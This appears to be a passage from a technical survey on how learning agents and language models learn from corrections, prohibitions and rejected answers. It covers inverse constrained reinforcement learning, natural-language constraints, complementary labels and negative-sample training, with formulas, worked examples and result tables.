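A correction also has to make sense as a response to what the learner just did. Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*, use this requirement to teach a simulated agent color words and the hidden rules about color it must follow when stacking ten blocks into towers. The agent doesn't know any color words at first. They had introduced the task in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, modelling it on how expert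 teachers correct apprentices.

Suppose the agent puts block A on block B. The teacher points at the tower and says, "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks." This could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The agent assumes that the teacher objects only when a move breaks a rule, and that the sentence states that rule. Each meaning then implies something about the colors of the two blocks.

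| Rule the teacher may mean | Block A (on top) | Block B (underneath) |
|---|---|---|
| Every red block must be on a blue block | Red | Not blue |
| Every blue block must have a red block on it | Not red | Blue |

No other combination fits. If A were red and B blue, the tower would break neither rule, and if A weren't red and B weren't blue, the correction would be irrelevant to the move.

The agent can't yet tell which row is right, so it asks, "Is the block I just placed red?" If the answer is yes, it learns the first rule, gains an example of red and knows that B isn't blue. If the answer is no, it learns the second rule, gains an example of blue and knows that A isn't red.

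Later, the agent can often skip the question. Let *a* be its probability that A is red and *b* its probability that B is blue. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the move broke the first one is:

P(first rule) = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, this probability is 0.9. The agent asks a question only when neither rule reaches 0.7, so here it proceeds without asking. It also uses its knowledge of "red" to learn about "blue", lowering the probability that B is blue from 0.5 to 0.1.

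The agent can also learn from silence, because the teacher always objects to a move that breaks a rule. When the hidden goal contained both rules in the table, treating silence as approval cut the average number of mistakes from 17.7 to 12.8. With other goals the reduction was smaller, for instance from 23.6 to 22.3. Appelgren and Lascarides acknowledge that a human teacher might be silent because they weren't looking.

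Their simulated teacher also never made a mistake. In *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (2021), they adapted the method to a teacher whose corrections were sometimes wrong, and the agent still learned its task.

### A bare "no" and an explained one

To measure how much the words helped, Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with one that knew only that the teacher had said "no" and where the teacher had pointed. When the teacher objected to putting block A on block B, the second agent could conclude only that blocks of A's color shouldn't go on blocks of B's color. A third agent remembered nothing from one building problem to the next. The table gives the average number of mistakes each agent made over 50 problems.

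| Hidden rules | No memory between problems | Bare "no" and pointing | "No" with the broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One about which color goes on which, one limiting how many blocks of a color a tower may have | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two about which color goes on which | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three about which color goes on which | 288 | 126 | 38 |

Even the bare "no" prevented more than half of the mistakes. Adding the rule prevented 70% to 80% of the rest. Some of this gain came from the agent's questions, since the agent that heard only "no" couldn't ask any.

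A teacher can also offer an alternative without giving a reason. *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2023) sets out three levels of help for an agent learning to recognise glasses. The first teacher says only that something is not a brandy glass, and the second adds that it is a burgundy glass. The third also explains how the two differ, for example by saying that brandy glasses have short stems. The agent can then infer that burgundy glasses don't have short stems and that the two kinds are probably alike in other ways. Agents that used such explanations and their implications needed fewer examples to learn.

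In a later experiment, suggesting a replacement part without giving a reason barely helped. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026), simulated agents built toy trucks from unfamiliar parts. When an agent used a part that broke a rule, one teacher said, in effect, "Use this instead of this", while another stated the rule, such as "Dump trucks have a dumper". Across 30 runs of 40 building tasks, agents that stored the suggested replacements did not reliably outperform agents that learned only the names of the parts. Agents that heard the rules made fewer errors, although they were no better at recognising parts.

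The result depends on how narrowly the agent interpreted each replacement. If the teacher told it to use a red cabin of one type instead of a blue cabin of another type on a dump truck, it would avoid that type of blue cabin only on dump trucks, and only when that type of red cabin was available. A learner might identify what several replacements have in common by comparing them, which Park and colleagues suggest as future work.

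The trucks and the towers also both had arbitrary rules that no one could guess from common sense. An assistant that hears "no" as it carries a hand-painted mug to the dishwasher can guess the reason, so an explanation would probably add less than it would with the trucks or towers.

### Corrections that outlast the conversation

Recent robots can carry what they learn from one conversation into the next. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot that made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham had to remember what a user liked, ignore unrelated remarks and change its plan when the user's preferences changed. It got 20 of 24 subtasks right. The test was small and doesn't show which kinds of correction the robot learned from best.

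*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) deals more directly with the scope of a correction. It presents FLEX, a system that keeps a list of features for a robot to take into account, such as its distance from certain objects. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance from the laptop to the list, widen this to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance from a bowl.

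The researchers compared FLEX with an earlier method that could only add features, using a scale from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best. The earlier method scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when the robot needed to widen a feature it already had. Over a series of corrections, FLEX consistently outperformed this method and two others. The researchers also tested FLEX with a real robot arm and corrections in people's own words.

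How far to widen a feature still depends on the person's unstated reason. Someone worried about a laptop because it holds the only copy of their thesis might not mind the robot carrying coffee over a calculator. Removing features carries a risk similar to the one in Sumers and colleagues' second rule, because someone who asked the robot last week to keep away from the bowl may still want that, even if they mention only the laptop today.

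FLEX also uses a correction only as evidence about which features matter, not about how much they matter or whether they are good or bad. After a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot considers its distance from electronics, but it learns from demonstrations that it should stay away from them.

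## Inferring what is forbidden from what experts avoid

FLEX couldn't identify what mattered in the demonstrations until someone spoke up about the laptop, but often nobody says anything. Suppose the mug's owner never mentions the dishwasher but washes that one mug by hand every evening, even though they like to finish quickly and the machine has room. An assistant could infer that the mug isn't supposed to go in. Researchers call the problem of inferring constraints from an expert's behaviour inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, which starts with the constraints and works out how to behave.

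An unused option is evidence of a ban only if the expert would otherwise have wanted it. The owner never puts the mug in the oven either, but the oven wouldn't clean it, so the assistant can't tell whether using the oven is forbidden. Most methods therefore assume that the learner already knows the reward.

### Rewards with a ceiling on costs

A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice. It lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. A constrained version adds a cost for each step and a ceiling ε on the total:

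maximise E[Σ γ^*t* · *r*(*s*, *a*)] subject to E[Σ γ^*t* · *c*(*s*, *a*)] ≤ ε

Here *r* and *c* are the reward and cost of taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, E is the average over the possible random outcomes, and γ gives later steps less weight. Costs are never negative, so a ceiling of zero, like the one for the mug, is a hard constraint. A higher ceiling is a soft constraint, which has to hold only on average.

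*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a generic model of driving in which cars can reach 500 km/h and accelerate at 12 m/s². On one road, drivers stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because their engines can't accelerate faster. The method treats both as constraints, since behaviour alone doesn't show whether an action is forbidden or impossible. A learner with a better engine could therefore obey an acceleration limit that nobody meant to set.

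### Finding the missing option

Scobee and Sastry assume that experts choose better routes more often, using the same exponential formula as reward-rational choice. If *C* is a set of bans, the chance that an expert takes route ξ is:

P(ξ | *C*) = exp(*R*(ξ)) / *Z*(*C*) if *C* allows ξ, and 0 otherwise

*R*(ξ) is the route's total reward, scaled by how reliably experts choose high-reward routes. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*R*) over all routes that *C* allows. For several independent demonstrations, the learner multiplies their probabilities.

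The rewards of the demonstrated routes are the same whatever the bans are, so *C* affects the result only through *Z*. Each ban removes routes from the sum and makes the remaining ones more likely. The best-fitting set of bans therefore removes as much as possible from *Z* without ruling out anything an expert did. Checking every combination would take too long, so the method adds one ban at a time:

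1. Predict how experts would behave with no constraints.
2. Among the states, actions and features that no demonstration includes, find the one that the predicted routes include most often.
3. Forbid it and predict the behaviour again.
4. Repeat until another ban would barely bring the predictions closer to what the experts did.

Scobee and Sastry prove that the bans chosen with this shortcut cover at least 63% of the predicted probability that the best set of the same size would cover.

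Suppose four routes, A, B, C and D, are equally good, and six demonstrations use only A and B.

| Forbidden routes | Chance of each demonstrated route | Likelihood of all six demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4096 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/729 |
| C and D | 1/2 | 1/64 |

The demonstrations are 64 times as likely if C and D are both forbidden as they are if no route is. Avoiding a bad route is much weaker evidence that it is forbidden, because experts would seldom use it anyway. If there were also a route E worth three points less than the others, forbidding it would make the demonstrations only 8% more likely.

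### Knowing when to stop

Unless constrained, this method would forbid everything the experts didn't do, because that always fits the demonstrations best. This is the size principle applied to permitted behaviour, and its limiting case is residual prohibition.

Such a learner would often be wrong. If six experts each pick one of four equally good routes at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one route goes unused. Using maximum likelihood, the learner would then infer that any unused route is forbidden, even though all four are allowed.

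Scobee and Sastry prevent this with a stopping rule based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted behaviour is from the observed behaviour. The learner stops adding bans when the next one would lower the divergence by less than a set threshold. If the six experts split evenly between A and B, the divergence is 0.69 with no bans, 0.41 after a ban on C, and zero after a ban on D as well. The first ban lowers it by 0.29 and the second by 0.41, so the learner forbids both routes if the threshold is below 0.29 and neither if it is higher. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, at which the learner would forbid both.

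Scobee and Sastry chose the divergence because it depends on the proportions in the demonstrations but not on how many there are. As a result, the rule gives the same result for six demonstrations as for six hundred if both sets split evenly between A and B, although six hundred would be far better evidence of a ban.

Assigning each ban a prior probability does take the number into account. Suppose each route independently has the same chance of being banned before the learner sees any demonstrations. The table shows the resulting probability that C is banned if all the demonstrations use A or B.

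| Prior chance of a ban on each route | After 6 demonstrations | After 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | over 99% |
| 10% | 47% | over 99% |
| 1% | 6% | 96% |

With six demonstrations, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Scobee and Sastry assume that every set of bans is equally likely, which corresponds to the first row. In a kitchen or on a road, where most things are allowed, a much lower prior probability for each ban would be more sensible.

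The table also assumes that the demonstrations are independent. If all 20 came from one commuter who takes A on weekdays and B at weekends, they would mostly show that person's habits.

In Scobee and Sastry's tests, more demonstrations led to fewer false bans. With fewer than ten and a very low threshold, the learner could match the observed behaviour closely while inferring many bans that didn't exist. With 100 demonstrations in a nine-by-nine grid, it correctly found bans on a feature, an action and some states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the experts were crossing from the bottom left to the bottom right and had no reason to move that way. Missing that ban does no harm on the same journey, but a robot that reused the inferred bans on a journey to the top left could break the missed one.

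In another experiment, the learner first worked out the reward from people crossing an empty space. It then used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. It correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it also marked three clear squares of floor as blocked.

### Neural, Bayesian and soft versions

Listing bans one by one isn't practical when a robot's position and speed can take any value. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the list with a neural network that estimates the probability that an action is allowed in a given state. The probability that a whole route is allowed is the product of these estimates, so one clearly forbidden step rules it out. Training raises the estimates for what experts did and lowers them for what the learner's current policy does. An extra term penalizes forbidding too much, which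 serves the same purpose as the stopping rule.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the original method to worlds where actions have uncertain results. Any step near a cliff carries some risk of falling, so a rule against all risk could forbid every step. The extended method therefore estimates how much risk the experts accept as well as what they avoid.

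Bayesian versions assign a probability to each possible constraint instead of choosing one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version by Subramanian and colleagues in which the designer sets a confidence level and the learner infers a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The method can also indicate when the designer has collected enough demonstrations.

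Other versions infer soft constraints, which limit the average across cases rather than each case. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an expert with an energy limit of three units, whose trips use two, two and five. A learner inferring a hard constraint can't set the limit below five, but one inferring a soft constraint can set it at three, the average. The method first finds the best behaviour under the current constraint. It then adjusts the constraint function to assign that behaviour a higher value, while keeping the expert's average value within the limit, and repeats both steps. In theory this converges on the expert's behaviour, but the practical version uses an easier calculation without that guarantee.

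*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces seven test environments for comparing methods. In five of them, a simulated robot earns more reward by crossing a forbidden line. In the other two, a car drives among traffic recorded on German highways and must stay below 40 m/s in one and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. The experts were simulated agents given the rules, because nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers obey. The table shows how often each method broke the hidden constraint in 100 test runs.

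| Environment | Penalties learned by an adversarial network | Classifier | Neural maximum likelihood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

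No method was best everywhere. The adversarial method, which trains a network to tell the experts' actions from the learner's and penalizes the latter, had the fewest violations on the highway but drove badly, with an average reward under the speed limit of −19.3, compared with −0.9 for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method had the highest reward in four of the seven environments, apparently because it had to satisfy many plausible constraints at once, which made it cautious. It still broke the distance rule in nearly a third of runs.

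These experts never broke the rules. When Liu and colleagues added demonstrations that broke them, all the methods had more violations. Neural maximum likelihood was the most robust, although it too got much worse when 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. Scobee and Sastry's original method is more fragile, because if one expert crosses a forbidden square even once, the learner can never infer that the square is forbidden.

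### Forbidden or just unattractive?

Experts might avoid C because it is off limits or because they dislike it. In the example with four routes, suppose there are no bans, but C and D each carry a penalty of *w* points that the learner doesn't know about. The likelihood of the six demonstrations is then:

[1 / (2 + 2 · exp(−*w*))]⁶

A one-point penalty explains the demonstrations only 15% as well as a ban on both routes, a three-point penalty 75% as well, and a five-point penalty 96% as well. If the data can't distinguish a five-point penalty from a ban, the choice between them depends on the learner's assumptions. A method that takes the reward as known will attribute any avoidance the reward doesn't explain to a constraint, even when the real cause is a mistake in the reward. For example, if C is only muddy and the designer forgot to include people's dislike of mud in the reward, the learner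 will conclude that C is forbidden.

If C becomes ten points better than the other routes and experts still don't use it, any penalty must be larger than about ten points. No number of such cases can prove that the penalty is unlimited, but one expert who takes C for a large enough gain shows that avoiding C isn't a hard constraint, unless the choice was a mistake.

Whether the learner infers a ban or a penalty matters when it moves to a new task. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the shortest path earns 10 points and the second shortest earns 9, but experts always take the second. The learner could infer that some place on the shortest path is off limits, or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5 points. Either way, it takes the second path, since the penalty would reduce the first to 8.5. If the second path then becomes slower and earns only 8, a learner that inferred a ban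 still takes it, while one that inferred a penalty switches to the first path and goes through the place that every expert avoided.

Liu and colleagues present this as a reason to learn constraints, which hold whatever the rewards are. That is an advantage only if the experts were obeying a real constraint. If they just disliked the place, as much as they would dislike losing 1.5 points, the learner with the penalty is doing what they would want, and the learner with the ban wastes their time.

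Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) ask in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* whether people should always obey the speed limit or may break it in an emergency. They think a learner should be able to represent such trade-offs, so their method infers a penalty for each constraint and subtracts it from the known reward. To compare it with methods that learn outright bans, they convert each penalty into a probability that the constraint exists, which is high when the penalty is unusually large.

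### When the reward is unknown too

If the learner knows neither the reward nor the constraints, infinitely many combinations of the two could explain the same demonstrations. Experts who never use C might be obeying a ban or following a preference, and their choice between A and B could also reflect either. Gaurav and colleagues say this is why they assume the reward is known. Methods that drop this assumption must replace it with another, as several examples in Liu and colleagues' survey show.

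Jang and colleagues split the total reward into a task and a constraint. The designer picks the features that belong to the task, and the learner explains as much of the reward as it can with those features and treats the rest as the constraint. If the designer forgets to list "smooth road surface" as a task feature, the learner will treat a preference for smooth roads as a constraint, and the robot will carry it over to its next task.

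Lindner and colleagues learn from experts who pursue different goals under the same constraints, without inferring those goals. They describe each expert's behaviour by its average features, such as time taken and energy used, and allow the learner any behaviour whose features are a weighted average of the experts'. Suppose one expert takes ten minutes and uses two units of energy, and another takes four minutes and uses six units. The learner may take seven minutes and use four units. If the hidden constraint is a ceiling on some weighted sum of these features, and both experts stay under it, every mixture of their behaviour does too.

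The learner is safe, but it treats anything outside these mixtures as forbidden, so it can't use two units of energy and four minutes, even if that would suit everyone. Scobee and Sastry look for the few bans that best explain the experts' detours, whereas Lindner and colleagues forbid everything the experts haven't shown to be safe. According to the survey, forbidding this much can make the learner perform very badly on new tasks.

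When the rewards are known, comparing behaviour across different tasks can also help to separate constraints from goals. A courier who avoids the same street when delivering flowers, pianos and pizza probably has a reason unrelated to the cargo. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a single constraint that explains behaviour across several tasks. Their method also needs the designer to supply a set of plausible constraints for the learner to search.

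Most of this research is done in simulation, and according to the survey, few researchers have tested whether inferred constraints work in the real world. Real constraints also change with conditions. Drivers leave a small gap when merging in slow traffic and a much larger one when merging at speed in the rain, so a single minimum distance learned from both would be dangerous in the rain or needlessly cautious in a traffic jam.

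### Constraints in plain English

A person can avoid much of this guesswork by writing the constraint down. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced HazardWorld, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent collects rewards while obeying a written prohibition. Online workers wrote the prohibitions after seeing a picture of the environment and a description of the rule. They produced 984 for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot, of three kinds:

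- Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may do something, such as stepping on lava at most five times.
- Relational rules set a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps from water.
- Sequential rules depend on what has already happened, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

In the grid world, the agent sees a seven-by-seven area around it. During training, a ball is worth 1 point, a box 2 and a key 3. In the test, the layouts and the wording of the rules are new, and the key is worth −3. The agent must therefore change its goal while still obeying the same kinds of rule. It also no longer receives a signal when it breaks one.

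Yang and colleagues built an agent with two parts. One reads the rule, marks the forbidden squares in view and estimates how many violations the rule allows. The other uses this information to decide where to go. They compared the agent with a single network that received the text and the view together. The two-part agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. Removing the map of forbidden squares raised violations beyond the permitted number by 67%, although the full agent had almost none in that test.

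The agent doesn't have to infer how far a rule extends, because its training data label every forbidden square. A rule about water also carries no information about the goal, because Yang and colleagues drew a rule at random for each episode, regardless of the rewards. The literal reading is therefore correct here, although it wasn't for the robot at the pond.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removes the need for those labels. Its agent uses language models to interpret the rule and predict whether an action would break it, while the methods it was compared with received the true costs. The agent sometimes mistakes a safe but risky-looking action for a violation, which makes it more cautious than the rule requires.

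*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) returns to inferring the constraint, but from examples of bad behaviour as well as good. The agent reads descriptions such as "You are in room (x, y)" and must cross a five-by-five grid without entering a danger zone. Partway through training, a second danger zone appears. The framework is meant to learn rewards and constraints together, but in the experiment the researchers set the reward in advance. In the simple version of the agent, the learned constraint was a table of numbers rather than a sentence.

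They tested this simple version and one built on DistilBERT, a small language model. The table shows the results after the second danger zone appeared.

| Agent | Source of the constraint | Reached the goal safely | Violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 19% | 2.59 |
| Simple | Written by hand | 21% | 1.86 |
| Simple | Learned from examples | 23% | 1.52 |
| DistilBERT | None | 29% | 2.18 |
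| DistilBERT | Written by hand | 90% | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT | Learned from examples | 20% | 0.00 |

The simple agent with the learned constraint had about 40% fewer violations than the one without a constraint, but each group had only ten runs and the results varied widely. The DistilBERT agent with the learned constraint had no violations, but it reached the goal only 20% of the time. The spread of its scores implies that about two runs in ten always succeeded and the others never did. An agent that stands still also has no violations, so the 90% success rate with the handwritten constraint is more impressive.

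Chua and colleagues' labeling may add to the difficulty. If an attempt enters a danger zone, they mark every step in it as a violation, including the harmless ones on the way there, so the agent isn't told which step was wrong. It can learn that the harmless steps are safe only if it sees them in enough successful attempts. In the simple version, some harmless moves ended up with slightly raised danger scores.

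## Training language models on rejected answers

Chua and colleagues gave their agent examples of both good and bad behaviour, but some systems have to learn from exclusions alone. In the simplest case, a classifier learns to sort items such as pictures of handwritten digits. Each training picture has only a complementary label, such as "not an 8", which names a class the picture doesn't belong to.

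### Labels that rule out one class

*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed using labels that each rule out one wrong class. These labels take less work to collect because annotators don't have to search a long list for the right class, but each one carries less information. With ten equally likely digits, naming the right one is about 22 times as informative as ruling out a wrong one.

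Ishida and colleagues showed that a classifier can still learn from complementary labels alone. Their method assumes, as *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) explains, that annotators choose at random among the wrong classes. With *K* classes, the chance that a label excludes class *k* is then:

P("not *k*") = [1 − P(*k*)] / (*K* − 1)

Rearranging this gives the probability of the class itself:

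P(*k*) = 1 − (*K* − 1) · P("not *k*")

Suppose annotators label many similar-looking pictures of digits by naming a digit that each picture is not. If they never say "not a 3", all the pictures are 3s, and if they say "not an 8" one time in nine, none of the pictures is an 8. The factor *K* − 1, which is 9 here, also magnifies chance variation. With 100 labels, the estimated probability of a digit that never appears in the pictures would typically be off by about 0.28.

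Real annotators may not choose at random which wrong answer to rule out. Someone looking at a 3 may find it easier to say "not a 1" than "not an 8", because a 3 looks much less like a 1. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a 1, a 3 or an 8, and an annotator labels it "not an 8". If annotators choose at random, 1 and 3 remain equally likely. But if they say "not a 1" for nine in ten 3s and "not an 8" for the rest, and choose at random for 1s, then "not an 8" is five times as likely for a 1 as for a 3, and the probability of a 1 is 0.83. If they instead prefer to rule out near misses, and say "not an 8" for nine in ten 3s, the probability of a 1 is 0.36.

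The sampling assumption therefore matters as much here as it did for Mozart and the falling rock. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* corrects for the bias by estimating how often annotators exclude each class, given the true class. With those probabilities, the classifier provably converges to the one that ordinary labels would have produced. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) covers a more general case where each item can have any number of excluded classes, from none to all but one.

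*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret's finding that language models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Its method therefore trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Where the probability goes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token *v* a score *z*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

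*p*ᵥ = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σ exp(*z*)

Training on a rejected answer lowers the probability of its tokens. This works even if the model would process the word "not" incorrectly in a prompt, because the training changes the token scores directly. But the probabilities must sum to one, so other tokens must become more likely.

To find out which ones gain, take the logarithm of the penalised token's probability:

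log *p*ᵧ = *z*ᵧ − log Σ exp(*z*)

Raising the penalised token's score by a tiny amount raises this quantity by 1 − *p*ᵧ times that amount. Raising another token's score by the same amount lowers it by that token's probability times the amount. Training changes each score in proportion to its effect on this quantity, so with a step size of 1, a penalty lowers the penalised token's score by 1 − *p*ᵧ and raises every other token's score by that token's probability.

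Suppose a model chooses what to do with the mug, and treat each option as a single token. The owner rejects the dishwasher.

| Option | Before | Change in score | After one penalty | Plain rescaling, same fall | After four penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.014 |
| Wash by hand | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.443 | 0.420 | 0.940 |
| Leave on the table | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.038 |
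| Throw away | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

The most likely alternative gains the most probability, whether or not the owner wants it. Plain rescaling, the literal reading, also favors washing by hand, but it keeps washing by hand 3.75 times as likely as leaving the mug on the table. A penalty multiplies the ratio of any two remaining options by *e* raised to the difference between their probabilities, so here the ratio rises to 4.7 after one penalty and to about 25 after four. By then, leaving the mug is less likely than it was before the owner complained, even though it is the right answer if the owner only wanted to finish their tea.

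Penalising an option that is already unlikely has stranger effects. Suppose the owner of the original mug says not to throw it away. A single penalty lowers the probability of throwing it away from 2% to 0.5%, but also raises that of using the dishwasher from 60% to 69%. Washing by hand drops from 30% to 25% and leaving the mug from 8% to 5%, although the owner objected to neither.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax function, and according to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), Ren and Sutherland found it even in a simple logistic regression. *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes making smaller updates for rejected answers that are already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) instead proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

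### Penalising wrong answers in mathematics

Penalties can work well, even though these calculations make them look risky. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, examined a common way to train models on mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the correct attempts and penalises the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on only its correct attempts and another on only its wrong attempts. They call the second method negative sample reinforcement.

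They trained the models on 7,500 problems from the MATH data set, with eight attempts per problem, and tested them on other MATH problems and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO are standard methods that use both correct and wrong attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 |
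|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, correct attempts weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one try, the model trained only on its incorrect attempts scored within two points of the best method on every test. With 256 tries, it matched or beat the untrained model on every test, while the model trained only on correct attempts did worse than the untrained model on all of them. Reinforcing correct attempts concentrated probability on a few solutions, so further tries added less.

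The results for many tries are less certain on the competition problems, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The model trained on wrong attempts solved 16 and the untrained model solved 14. The difference on MATH between learning from correct attempts and learning from wrong ones is more convincing.

The penalty in these experiments is also weaker than the one in the mug example. Zhu and colleagues lower the penalised token's probability rather than its logarithm, which multiplies every change in score by that probability. For an option at 2%, the changes are a fiftieth as large, so penalising it barely raises the probability of the most likely option. The model is also penalised only for answers it has just produced, and it seldom produces unlikely ones.

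Zhu and colleagues conclude from this formula that penalties preserve diversity, since they move probability to other plausible tokens. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same formula but argues that penalties favor tokens that are already likely, "starving" valid but less likely lines of reasoning until the model collapses onto a few.

The mug example suggests that both can happen, at different stages. One penalty on the dishwasher raises the uncertainty among the four options from 1.37 bits to 1.49, because it takes probability from the favorite. Four penalties reduce the uncertainty to 0.40 bits, because most of the probability has moved to a new favorite. Zhu and colleagues found that diversity stayed close to the untrained model's throughout their training runs. But they also report that performance declined noticeably when they continued with penalties alone for hundreds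 of steps. Including the correct attempts at a tenth of the weight prevented this decline.

### Staying close to a reference model

Another way to prevent a collapse is to keep the model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, developed a method that can learn from rejected answers alone. It maximises:

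−(average log-probability of rejected answers) − β · KL(reference, model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Scobee and Sastry used to decide when to stop adding bans. Here it measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets how much weight that distance gets.

This second term restores the literal reading. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive the formula by taking the reference model, removing the rejected answers and rescaling the rest. Suppose the only rejected answer is the dishwasher and training can set each probability freely. When β is 2, the best model gives the dishwasher 0.20, washing by hand 0.60, leaving the mug 0.16 and throwing it away 0.04. The last three keep their original proportions. When β is about 1.67, the dishwasher gets zero and the result is exactly the literal reading. If β is any lower, the formula has no maximum, because pushing the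 dishwasher's probability closer to zero always improves the score.

In their experiments too, learning from rejections alone worked only with a strong enough pull toward the reference. On simulated tasks such as making a humanoid run, β had to be above 1, and without the KL term performance could quickly collapse. Learning from accepted actions alone worked about equally well at every value of β they tried.

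Rejections helped most clearly in a block-stacking task. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had recordings of 140,000 robot episodes, many of them bad. They used a learned estimate of future reward to mark actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected.

| What the robot learned from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitating all episodes, plus accepted actions | 26 |
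| Imitating all episodes, plus rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The rejections were valuable because the robot learned what to do by copying all the other examples. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the data set to make the effect strong, by including few good examples in the labelled part.

They then trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and they treated the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. The model could learn from rejected answers alone if β was high enough, but it learned faster from both kinds. Rejected answers were only ranked below the others, so some may have been good. The pull toward the reference limits the damage from penalising them.

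### When every attempt fails

Zhu and colleagues' models solved many problems before the training began. Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025), in *BaNEL*, studied tasks so hard that a model may never produce a correct answer. They report that penalising failures for a long time destroys what the model learned earlier, so their method doesn't penalise them directly. It goes through four steps:

1. Generate a batch of attempts and check them.
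2. Train a separate model to imitate the failures.
3. Generate more attempts and discard those that the failure model finds relatively likely, compared with the original model.
4. Train the original model on the attempts that remain, and repeat.

The failure model determines how far each exclusion extends. If it discards 90% of attempts and all of them are failures, the success rate among the remaining attempts is ten times higher. If it also discards correct answers, the gain shrinks or disappears.

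In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a model to draw zeros and then looked for drawings that exactly matched one of 50,000 sixes. The best success rate during training averaged 13,500 times the original rate, so the model had learned something about what makes a drawing fail. But the original rate was 8 × 10⁻²⁶, so success was still unrealistic, at about one in 10²¹.
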